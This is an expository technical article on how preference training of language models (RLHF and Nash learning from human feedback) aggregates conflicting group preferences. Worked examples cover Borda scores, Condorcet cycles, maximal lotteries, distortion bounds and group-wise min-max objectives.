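# Aligning AI models with groups whose preferences conflict: from two-player zero-sum games to general-sum games and bargaining

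## Learning from comparisons as a game between two copies of a model

Preference training is the stage at which developers adjust a language model's answers to human judgements. A model pre-trained on large amounts of text can continue a passage, but it cannot reliably follow instructions or avoid answers that people dislike. Nobody can fully specify what makes an open-ended answer good, but people can pick the better of two answers. Developers therefore collect comparisons, each recording which of two responses to a prompt an annotator chose.

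Most methods for learning from comparisons treat annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise. This does little harm when the prompt asks for working code. But on prompts about abortion, or about how bluntly to deliver bad news, people pick different answers because they want different things, and a training method has to set how much weight each preference gets. Game theory entered this field largely through Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), a training method in which two copies of a model compete to give the answer that people prefer. A conflict between groups of people is also a game, but with different players and payoffs, and it is not obvious how much of the mathematics still applies.

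### Fitting a reward to comparisons

For each prompt, a language model gives a probability distribution over possible responses. That distribution is the model's policy, $\pi$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability of response $y$. (The prompt can stay out of the notation, since the arguments below apply to one prompt at a time.)

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, trace its central assumption to older statistical models of how people choose, for instance between modes of urban transport. The assumption is the Bradley–Terry model: every response has a single number, its reward $r(y)$, and the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference between their rewards,

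$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

Equal rewards mean even odds, and a gap of 1 means that about 73% of choices go to the better response. Developers fit the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely, using a neural network that can also score responses no annotator has seen. They then train the policy to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

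Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model before preference training. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy gives more probability to responses that the reference policy rarely gave. The fitted reward is reliable only near the responses that annotators judged, so without the penalty, training would push the policy toward responses whose reward is mistakenly high. The best policy has the closed form $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$. As $\tau$ shrinks toward zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward.

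When annotators disagree, fitting a reward to their comparisons acts as a voting rule. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) consider an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a score for each response that can be set independently. In that case, the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda score. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

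*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which RLHF favours an option that most people rank below another. Two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each other colour by three votes to two. Yet red has the highest Borda score, with seven pairwise wins against six for blue and two for green. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues used RLHF to train a small open model on 2,048 synthetic comparisons from this population, the model put nearly all the probability on red. When they removed green from the options, the same procedure put nearly all of it on blue. Including green, which nobody ranks first, therefore changed the choice between the other two. Red is less clearly the wrong answer than Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest, since everyone ranks it first or second and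 two of the five rank blue last.

### The preference game

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that learns from comparisons without using a reward. It starts from a preference oracle, a function that takes two responses and gives the probability $P(y \succ y')$ that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. In practice, a neural network that takes both responses as input approximates the oracle. The only condition on the oracle is that $P(y \succ y') + P(y' \succ y) = 1$, which holds as long as indifferent people toss a coin. A response compared with itself therefore scores one half.

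The comparison extends from responses to whole policies. Draw one response from each policy, ask a random person which is better, and take the probability that $\pi$ wins:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \sum_{y,\,y'} \pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y \succ y').$$

NLHF then looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

For each candidate $\pi$, the inner minimum finds the rival that beats $\pi$ most often. The outer maximum then picks the candidate that loses least often to its strongest rival.

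This is a two-player game in which one copy of the model chooses $\pi$ and receives $P(\pi \succ \pi')$, while the other chooses $\pi'$ and receives $P(\pi' \succ \pi)$. The game is constant-sum because the payoffs add up to 1. It is also symmetric because both copies choose from the same policies, the same oracle judges them, and swapping roles swaps their payoffs. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) expresses both properties in one matrix equation, where the table $P$ of the oracle's probabilities plus its transpose equals a table of ones.

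Symmetry gives the method its main guarantee. If we subtract one half from every entry, each payoff becomes a margin of victory and the two copies' margins add up to zero. Let $v$ be the largest margin that one copy can guarantee itself. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the other copy can hold it to $v$, and so can guarantee itself $-v$. But the copies have identical options, so each can guarantee the same amount. Hence $v = -v$, and $v$ is zero. A policy $\pi^*$ that secures this value therefore wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) spell out this derivation in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*. When both copies adopt $\pi^*$, neither gains by deviating alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

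Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this as a definition of alignment in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*. A policy counts as aligned if no other policy dominates it in comparisons, and no hidden utility function needs to exist. The idea is coherent but modest, since it guarantees only that the policy is preferred in at least half of all comparisons, with judges drawn at random from the whole population. It does not guarantee that half of the people will be content, let alone half of any particular group.

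The deployed version of NLHF includes the KL penalty. Each copy pays for its own drift from the reference policy, so the payoff becomes

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The two payoffs still add up to 1 with the penalty, but Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. Without the penalty, a game can have many. For example, if two phrasings of an answer are equally good against everything, any split of probability between them will do. A copy's payoff without the penalty is linear in its own policy, so several policies can tie for best. The KL term makes the payoff strictly concave, so each copy has a single best reply to any opponent. If $\pi$ and $\hat\pi$ were both equilibrium policies, both would be best replies to $\hat\pi$, because equilibrium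 strategies in constant-sum games are interchangeable. Since $\hat\pi$ has only one best reply, they would have to be the same policy.

There is a price. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, state the one-half guarantee only for the case where the KL terms are negligible. Rearranging the payoff shows what survives otherwise:

$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 + \tau\left(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right).$$

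A rival can beat $\pi^*$ more than half the time only if it is further from the reference than $\pi^*$ is.

### Majority cycles and maximal lotteries

The oracle can represent preferences that no reward can. The classic example is the Condorcet paradox, which is the starting point of *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025). In this example, a third of the population ranks three responses in the order $y_1, y_2, y_3$, a third ranks them $y_2, y_3, y_1$, and a third ranks them $y_3, y_1, y_2$. Each person's preferences are consistent, yet two thirds of the population prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two thirds prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two thirds prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. A reward that agreed with all three majorities would need $r(y_1) > r(y_2) > r(y_3) > r(y_1)$, which is impossible.

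Each response loses two to one to another, so the equilibrium must mix them, and it gives each one a third of the time. Against a policy that always answers $y_1$, this mixture wins $\tfrac13\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac23\right) = \tfrac12$ of comparisons, and by symmetry it also wins half against $y_2$ or $y_3$. When the majorities are unequal, each response's weight is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. If $y_1$ beats $y_2$ in 60% of comparisons, $y_2$ beats $y_3$ in 70% and $y_3$ beats $y_1$ in 60%, the margins over one half are 10, 20 and 10 points, so the policy answers $y_1$ half the time and $y_2$ and $y_3$ a quarter of the time each.

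The equilibrium policy can always give the same response even when preferences contain a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth narrowly beats each of them, so the equilibrium policy always gives the fourth. Liu and colleagues prove that, leaving exact ties aside, the equilibrium is a single response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other in pairwise majority votes, and that this equilibrium is then the only one.

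In voting theory, Germain Kreweras proposed this solution in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984 under the name of maximal lotteries. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over options that no other option beats on average in pairwise votes. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that NLHF without the KL penalty yields exactly this rule. When they trained a model on cyclic preferences among three colours, self-play produced each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF always produced a single, arbitrary colour.

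*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) proves that the rule is the only probabilistic voting rule with two consistency properties. First, if two separate electorates would both choose a lottery, their union must choose it too. Second, adding near-copies of one option must not change the probability of the others. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the theorem from idealised population shares to finite numbers of voters.

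How often cycles occur among real judgements of responses is less settled. Liu and colleagues show that if annotators' rankings are independent draws from a fairly broad family of random models, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, and a Condorcet winner becomes rare. Research on elections suggests that cycles are less common. Brandl and colleagues cite a review of 37 empirical studies, which concluded that the Condorcet paradox is possible but probably not widespread. They also cite simulations in which 15 voters with spatially structured preferences had a Condorcet winner 98% of the time with three options and 59% with fifty. A prompt has far more than fifty possible responses, which suggests that cycles are common, but disagreement over a contested question is probably more structured than independent random draws. In the extreme case where two groups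 of unequal size each vote as a bloc, no cycle can occur, because the larger group's ranking is the majority's ranking.

### From a linear program to self-play

Without the KL penalty the equilibrium is easy to compute in principle. A rival policy is a mixture of single responses, so its win rate is an average of theirs, and some single response does at least as well. It is therefore enough to guard against single responses:

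$$\text{maximise } v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_y \pi(y)\,P(y \succ y') \ge v \ \text{ for every } y', \qquad \sum_y \pi(y) = 1, \quad \pi(y) \ge 0.$$

The objective and all the constraints are linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear program, which standard solvers can handle in polynomial time. But the number of possible responses makes the program very large. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size Zeng and colleagues report for Llama 3, two-token answers alone give about 16 billion variables.

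Developers use self-play instead. In its simplest form, each round measures how often every response beats the current policy, multiplies that response's probability by $e^{\eta \times \text{win rate}}$ for some small step size $\eta$, and rescales. This is a form of mirror descent and a no-regret method, meaning that over $T$ rounds, the learner's average payoff falls short of the best fixed policy in hindsight by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. The current policy always scores exactly one half against itself, so no fixed policy can average more than one half plus this shortfall against the sequence of policies. That average is the same as the fixed policy's win rate against an equal mixture of all the policies in the sequence, so the same limit applies to the mixture. As $T$ grows, the limit approaches one half and the mixture converges to an equilibrium.

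It isn't possible to measure every response a real model could write, so Zhang and colleagues have the current model write pairs of responses, have the oracle label the better one in each pair, and fit the next model to those labels. Because the game is symmetric, they only need to train one model, which plays against versions of itself.

However, the convergence proof applies to the average of all past policies, and the last policy may behave quite differently. In the three-way cycle, when the policy leans towards $y_1$, $y_3$ becomes the better choice. A shift to $y_3$ then favours $y_2$, which in turn favours $y_1$ again. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that the last policy can circle the equilibrium without ever settling, and that a developer who wants to use the average instead has to store and run many versions of a large model.

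One remedy is Nash-MD, by Munos and colleagues, in which the current policy plays against a blend of itself and the reference policy. After $T$ rounds, its last policy is within $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$ of the equilibrium of the penalised game, not the original one, measured by KL divergence. The bound worsens as the penalty weakens, so halving $\tau$ requires four times as many rounds for the same guarantee. Wang and colleagues approach the equilibrium of the original game by repeatedly solving a penalised game and making the solution the new reference policy. Chen and colleagues avoid the penalty and prove that the error of the last policy eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round, provided some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. They also cite a result that algorithms of this family can be arbitrarily slow even with two options. All these results assume access to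 the oracle. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the theory as still limited when training has to learn the preferences as it goes.

Munos and colleagues tested their method on text summarisation, with a large language model as the judge. The judge preferred their best variant to an RLHF baseline about 60% of the time, while plain self-play roughly tied with the baseline. They warn against using these results to rank their method against RLHF, because the two rely on different learned models. The test also used only one judge, so it doesn't measure how the method performs when judges disagree.

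### The running example: two groups, three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the population has two groups. Group 1 has 60% of the people and group 2 has 40%. Each group values the responses as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (60%) | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Group 2 (40%) | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |

A and C are each one group's favourite and the other's worst outcome. B is a compromise that both groups like fairly well.

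Suppose everyone votes by their ranking. Group 1 ranks the responses A, B, C, and group 2 ranks them C, B, A. The oracle draws a person at random, so it gives a probability of 0.6 for A over B, A over C and B over C. A is the Condorcet winner, and the Nash policy always answers A. Self-play converges to this policy without cycling, because A gains on both B and C in every round. RLHF gives the same result when its KL penalty is small, because A also has the highest Borda score. With a reference policy that gives each response a third of the time, a stronger KL penalty makes A less dominant, but A remains the most likely answer. NLHF at $\tau = 0.1$ answers A, B and C about 58%, 25% and 17% of the time, and at $\tau = 0.01$ it answers A more than 99.9% of the time.

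Group 1 gets its best outcome and group 2 its worst. The equilibrium guarantee holds all the same: "always A" wins 60% of comparisons against B or C. Group 2 loses every one of those comparisons, and nothing in the game registers it, because **the players are two copies of the model and not the two groups**. The groups enter only through the oracle, as a weighted average

$$P(y \succ y') = 0.6\,P_1(y \succ y') + 0.4\,P_2(y \succ y'),$$

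where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the preferences within each group. Developers take that average before play starts. The second copy is no advocate for group 2. It faces the same averaged judge as the first copy, and it too ends up answering A.

The weights affect the result only by determining which group has the majority. At 51%, group 1 would still get A every time, but at 49% the policy would jump to C every time. Munos and colleagues say an advantage of the Nash solution is that it changes smoothly with the make-up of the population, but their example has three types of people whose preferences form a cycle, rather than two blocs.

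The result also depends on people voting by ranking. If they instead chose at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, with the values in the table as rewards, group 2's strong dislike of A would affect the vote shares. B would then beat A by about 52 to 48 and C by about 57 to 43, and the Nash policy would always answer B. When people vote by ranking, the oracle doesn't record how strong their preferences are, and the distortion results for pooled training bound the loss this can cause.

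"Constant-sum" describes only the win rates of the two copies, which add up to 1 for any population, including one in which everybody agrees. The groups' own payoffs add up to 1 under A, 1.4 under B and 1 under C, and both groups prefer B to a coin toss between A and C. The groups are therefore in a general-sum game, in which the parties can gain or lose together.

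## What is lost when groups are pooled into one preference

When developers average the two groups' preferences in the running example, they get three pooled win rates: A over B, A over C, and B over C. Many different populations produce the same three numbers. A method that uses only those numbers must treat these populations the same way, even when the best answer for one is a bad answer for another.

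### Who disagrees with whom

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which half of the population values three responses A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. The two halves have equal and opposite preferences on every pair, so every pooled comparison comes out at 50%. A reward model fitted to this data gives all three responses the same reward, and in the preference game every policy is an equilibrium, so neither method singles out B, the compromise that both halves value at ½. Chance variation in a finite dataset can tip the result to A or C, which gives one half of the population a response it values at 0.

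If each comparison is labeled with the party that made it, developers can fit a separate reward for each party. They can then see that B gives both parties ½, and an aggregation rule that protects the worse-off party will select B.

The pooled table would look the same if a different response were the compromise. Suppose half the population ranks the responses B, A, C and the other half ranks them C, A, B. Every pairwise win rate is again 50%, but A is now in the middle of both rankings. No analysis of the pooled win rates can distinguish this population from the previous one.

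The original example is a little weaker than it looks, because a coin toss between A and C also gives each party 0.5 on average. B is better only if people care about each answer they get rather than their average over many answers. The loss is clearer if both halves value B at 0.7. If people vote by their rankings, the pooled comparisons all stay at 50%, but B now gives everyone 0.7, while any mixture of A and C averages 0.5 across the population.

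Group labels are one remedy, and asking each person more than one question is another. Halpern and colleagues point out that a single comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the full mix of types, because one person's answers are correlated. In the example of Zhong and colleagues, if people vote by ranking, someone who prefers A to B always prefers B to C, whereas an indifferent person would give that pair of answers only by chance. A dataset that records which annotator made which comparisons therefore contains information about the groups that pooling discards.

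### All or nothing at 51%

Sometimes no compromise exists, and the question is how often the model should give each side's preferred response. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the running example's jump from A to C to its simplest case, in which a share ½ + ε of the population prefers one response and ½ − ε prefers the other. Without a KL penalty, both RLHF and NLHF produce a model that always gives the majority's preferred response, however small ε is.

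Kim and colleagues object that such a policy doesn't represent the people who were asked and is fragile. The fragility matters because developers only have a sample. If the true split is 51 to 49 and the dataset has 2,500 independent comparisons, the standard error of the measured share is about one percentage point. In roughly one dataset out of six, the smaller side will therefore appear larger, and the policy will always give the answer that side prefers.

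A KL penalty makes the jump less abrupt. With the same 51–49 split and a reference policy that gives each response half the time, RLHF gives the majority's response about 60% of the time at a penalty strength of $\tau = 0.1$ and 98% at $\tau = 0.01$, while NLHF gives it about 52% and 73% of the time. These percentages mostly reflect the strength of the penalty, so a developer who weakens it moves the policy towards the majority even though nobody's preferences have changed.

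Whether always siding with the majority counts as a loss depends on the standard. Suppose 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other, and each person values their favourite at 1 and the alternative at 0. Always giving the majority's favourite yields an average utility of 0.51, slightly better than the 0.50 from an even split. The objection is that 49% of people get nothing. Proportional rules address this by tying a response's probability to the share of people who favour it.

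### How much each side cares

In the running example, the average utilities are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A: } & 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6,\\
\text{B: } & 0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.7,\\
\text{C: } & 0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.4.
\end{aligned}
$$

B is best on average, but A wins when people vote by ranking. Each person's vote counts equally, even though group 1 gains only 0.3 from having A instead of B and group 2 loses 0.7.

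Votes can carry some information about intensity if people are less than perfectly consistent. Suppose each person $i$ has utilities $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley–Terry model,

$$P_i(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\beta\,(u_i(y) - u_i(y'))\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how sharply choices follow utilities, and $\beta = 1$ gives the Bradley–Terry votes already described for the running example. At $\beta = 5$, a person choosing between their best response (utility 1) and their worst (utility 0) picks the worst only 0.7% of the time, against 27% at $\beta = 1$. The pooled win rates of A over B are then

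$$
\begin{aligned}
\beta = 1:\quad & 0.6\,\sigma(0.3) + 0.4\,\sigma(-0.7) = 0.6 \times 0.574 + 0.4 \times 0.332 = 0.477,\\
\beta = 5:\quad & 0.6\,\sigma(1.5) + 0.4\,\sigma(-3.5) = 0.6 \times 0.818 + 0.4 \times 0.029 = 0.502.
\end{aligned}
$$

B's 52% majority at $\beta = 1$ turns into a 50.2% majority for A at $\beta = 5$, though the utilities are the same.

The reversal happens because $\sigma$ is nearly straight around zero and flattens out further away. Group 1 has one and a half times as many people as group 2, so B wins only if each member of group 2 leans towards B at least one and a half times as strongly as each member of group 1 leans towards A. Measured in utilities, the ratio is 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3. Measured by how far each person's choice probability is from one half, the ratio is 2.26 at $\beta = 1$, but it falls below 1.5 at about $\beta = 4.9$ and is 1.48 at $\beta = 5$.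 By then, group 2's members are already so likely to choose B that caring more would hardly change their choices. Consistent annotators, whom developers usually want, therefore reveal less about how much they care.

The problem would disappear if $\sigma$ were a straight line, because each pooled win rate would equal one half plus a constant times the difference in average utility, and the response with the highest average utility would win every comparison. Halpern and colleagues note that for any other curve, one cannot reliably identify the better response from pooled win rates, even when there are only two responses.

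### Why reward fitting ranks by Borda score

RLHF and NLHF use the same pooled win rates differently, and they can disagree about the running example. There is a short proof that RLHF's fitted rewards follow the Borda scores. Let $q(z)$ be the probability that response $z$ is drawn for a comparison. With unlimited data and a free reward for every response, the fit minimises

$$-\sum_{y,\,z} q(y)\,q(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

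At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $r(y)$ is zero, which gives

$$\underbrace{\sum_z q(z)\,P(y \succ z)}_{\text{Borda score of } y} \;=\; \sum_z q(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

The left side is the average win rate in the data, and the right side is the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict. The right side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward. When no single reward function can match the win rate of every pair, the fitted rewards still match each response's average win rate, with the errors spread over the pairs.

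Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments, and several people have rediscovered it since.

Here is how the two methods treat the running example without a KL penalty, if annotators see A, B and C equally often:

| Votes | A over B | A over C | B over C | NLHF answers | RLHF answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 47.7% | 54.6% | 57.1% | B | B |
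| $\beta = 5$ | 50.2% | 59.9% | 65.5% | A | B |
| By ranking | 60% | 60% | 60% | A | A |

At $\beta = 5$, NLHF selects A because A wins both of its comparisons. RLHF selects B because B loses only narrowly to A and does much better than A against C. This result reflects the usual argument for the Borda rule, that it rewards broadly acceptable responses and penalises divisive ones. Critics usually object that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

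RLHF's better result here also depends on how often annotators see C, a response that neither method would give. If C makes up less than about 4% of the responses drawn for comparison, A has the higher Borda score and RLHF answers A too. Cleaning the data can also make RLHF answer A. Halpern and colleagues report that many deployments replace the recorded votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. That turns the method into the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majorities they win. A's 50.2% majority over B then counts as a full win, and A ranks first.

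### How much average utility can pooling cost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad such mistakes can get. In their model, people have arbitrary utilities between 0 and 1 and make comparisons by the personal Bradley–Terry rule above, with the same $\beta$ for everyone. A method receives a growing number of these comparisons and returns a policy. Write $U(\pi)$ for the average utility of policy $\pi$ over the population. The distortion of a method is the worst case, over all populations, of

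$$\frac{\text{highest } U(\pi) \text{ of any allowed policy}}{U(\text{policy the method returns})}.$$

A distortion of 1 would mean the method always finds the best policy. If KL divergence from the reference policy is limited, "best" means the best policy within that limit.

No method can reach 1. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority values one special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the majority values the special response at 0 and every other response at a tiny positive amount. They choose the minority's size so that every pooled comparison comes out at exactly 50%. With $\beta = 5$ and a majority value of 0.01, the minority is about 2.5% of the population. The special response then has an average utility of 0.0247, about 2.5 times the 0.0098 of each other response. But the data look like fair coin tosses whichever response is special,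 so a method can only guess, and with many responses to choose from it will almost always guess wrong.

As the tiny amount shrinks towards zero, the ratio approaches

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is 1.08 at $\beta = 1$ and 2.53 at $\beta = 5$, and is close to $\beta/2$ from there on. No method can guarantee a distortion below $D(\beta)$ if each person makes one comparison. With more comparisons per person, a method could in principle detect the minority from correlated answers, as with the two-question surveys above. The lower bound still holds for any method that gives little probability to a response that loses all its pairwise contests, and this includes both RLHF and NLHF.

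NLHF achieves exactly $D(\beta)$. The proof bounds the curve $\sigma$ between two straight lines. For utility differences $d$ from 0 to 1, the curve $\sigma(\beta d) - \tfrac12$ bends downwards. It therefore lies below its tangent at zero and above the chord that joins its two endpoints:

$$\beta\,\ell\, d \;\le\; \sigma(\beta d) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta L\, d, \qquad L = \tfrac14, \quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12}{\beta}.$$

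Now take one person with utility $u$ for one response and $v$ for another. If $u \ge v$, the tangent gives an upper bound on the person's lean towards the first response. If $u < v$, the lean is negative, and the chord shows that it is at least a certain size. Since $\ell$ is never larger than $L$, one inequality covers both cases:

$$\sigma\big(\beta(u - v)\big) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\,(L\,u - \ell\,v).$$

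The right side is linear in the utilities, so averaging it over people and responses leaves only average utilities. Let $\pi^*$ be the NLHF policy and $\pi^\circ$ the allowed policy with the highest average utility. The equilibrium guarantee says that $\pi^*$ wins at least half of its comparisons against every allowed rival, and $\pi^\circ$ is one of those rivals. Hence

$$0 \;\le\; P(\pi^* \succ \pi^\circ) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\,\big(L\,U(\pi^*) - \ell\,U(\pi^\circ)\big),$$

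so $U(\pi^\circ)/U(\pi^*) \le L/\ell$, and $L/\ell$ is $D(\beta)$. The whole loss comes from the gap between the slopes of the two lines, which measures how far the curve is from straight. A KL limit changes nothing in the argument, because both policies in the game face the same limit. For NLHF with a penalty instead of a hard limit, the same bound holds against every policy that is no further from the reference than the trained one.

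The argument gives a weaker bound for RLHF, because a high Borda score only means that a response does well against an average opponent. Comparing that response with the best one requires applying the inequality twice, which gives an upper bound of $D(\beta)^2$ when there is no KL limit. Gölz and colleagues also give populations in which the loss is larger than NLHF's worst case. At $\beta = 5$, their formulas put RLHF's distortion between 3.5 and 6.4. Both methods do much better than this in the running example, where the loss from answering A instead of B is a factor of only $0.7/0.6 = 1.17$.

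### When a KL limit makes RLHF much worse

With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in $\beta$. In a simplified version of the example by Gölz and colleagues, there are three responses, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Almost everyone values $z$ at 1, $x$ at $1/\beta$ and $y$ at 0. A small minority values $y$ at 1 and the other two at 0. The reference policy gives $x$ and $y$ about half the time each and $z$ almost never. The KL limit lets the trained policy shift freely between $x$ and $y$ but keeps $z$ rare. The main choice is therefore between $x$ and $y$, and $x$ is better on average.

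Now suppose that nearly every response drawn for comparison is $z$. Both $x$ and $y$ almost always lose to $z$, and the reward model ranks them by how often they win. With $\beta = 4.6$ and a minority of 3.5%, $y$ beats $z$ in 4.4% of comparisons and $x$ beats $z$ in 4.3%. So $y$ gets the higher reward, and RLHF moves almost all the probability to $y$, which has one sixth of the average utility of $x$. At $\beta = 10$, a minority of one person in 6,000 is enough to cause the same reversal, and average utility falls by a factor of 600. NLHF avoids the mistake because its game compares $x$ with $y$ directly, and $x$ wins more than 70% of the time.

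The example requires annotators to spend nearly all their time on a response that the model hardly ever gives. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, have since answered this for RLHF with clipped rewards. They trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. In a representative regime, the distortion grows roughly like $\beta B$, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. With no mismatch, it grows in proportion to $\beta$, which is the best possible rate up to a constant. In the paper's plain-language summary, they conclude that diverse preferences alone do not usually make RLHF break down. That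 seems right for developers who collect comparisons on their own model's outputs, but it is less reassuring for those who reuse comparisons from other models.

RLHF's distortion also depends on how developers pair the responses. Gölz and colleagues show that it can be unlimited at any $\beta$ if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, while the bound for NLHF stays the same. They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

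### An average that protects no group

Gölz and colleagues suppose that a person picks their worst response over their best 1% of the time, which corresponds to $\beta \approx 4.6$ and a guarantee of 2.34 for NLHF. They consider this quite reasonable for a worst case. But the 1% is an assumption, and the guarantee weakens as people become more consistent. If everybody votes strictly by ranking, $\beta$ is infinite and the theorem gives no bound. A 51% majority that barely cares can then outvote a 49% minority with everything at stake, and the loss has no limit. Because the model also uses the same $\beta$ for everyone, a person's consistency is taken as strength of feeling, and a careful annotator with mild views would be mistaken for a passionate one.

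A policy can have the best possible distortion and still give a minority nothing. If both groups in the running example valued B at 0.55 instead of 0.7, A would have the highest average utility, 0.6, and a policy that always answers A would have the best possible distortion. Group 2 would still get zero utility. Gölz and colleagues describe high average utility as necessary but not sufficient for aligning a model with a diverse population.

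The guarantee holds for the population as a whole but not necessarily for each group, because the proof needs the trained policy to win at least half of its comparisons against the best alternative. NLHF ensures this only when the judge is a random member of the whole population. If the judges come only from group 2 and $\beta = 5$, "always A" wins 0.7% of its comparisons against C, so the first inequality in the proof fails. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, state this limitation explicitly and recover the bound for every group by letting the policy answer different groups differently.

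## Letting the opponent choose which group judges

In the pooled game, a random member of the whole population judges every comparison. The smallest change that puts the groups back into the game is to let the opponent pick the judge. One player, the learner, still chooses a policy. The other player, the adversary, chooses a rival response and also the group that compares the two. With $P_g$ for the preferences within group $g$, the learner looks for

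$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\;\min_{y'}\;P_g(\pi \succ y'), \qquad P_g(\pi \succ y') = \sum_y \pi(y)\,P_g(y \succ y').$$

A policy that scores well on this objective does about as well as every rival, or better, whichever group judges. The formula does not include the groups' sizes.

The game is still zero-sum, because the adversary's payoff is the negative of the learner's win rate. It can also still be written as a linear program. The pooled program has one constraint for each rival response, while this one has a constraint for each pair of a group and a rival response. With $K$ groups, it therefore has only $K$ times as many constraints.

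In NLHF, the game is symmetric, so each player can secure a win rate of one half. That symmetry disappears here because only the adversary chooses the judge. The adversary can always hold the learner's win rate to one half by copying its policy, so the value of the game is at most one half. It reaches one half only if a single policy is an equilibrium policy for every group separately.

The learner can also guarantee a win probability of at least $1/(2K)$, which is 0.25 for two groups, by picking one of the $K$ groups uniformly at random and answering from that group's Nash policy. Whichever group judges, the learner has picked that group's policy with probability $1/K$, and in that case it wins at least half the time.

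### Why the compromise can lose

In the running example with votes by ranking, let the policy answer A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. If the adversary picks group 1 and response A, B and C always lose and A ties with itself, so the learner's win rate is $a/2$. If the adversary picks group 2 and response C, the win rate is $c/2$. No other choice by the adversary gives a win rate below the smaller of these two. The best policy therefore answers A half the time and C half the time, and its value is 0.25, which equals the floor.

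This is an odd way to protect both groups, since both would be better off with B. But group 1 always votes for A over B and group 2 always votes for C over B, so B always loses to each group's favourite, just as that group's worst response does. The whole 0.25 comes from ties, when the policy and the rival give the same response.

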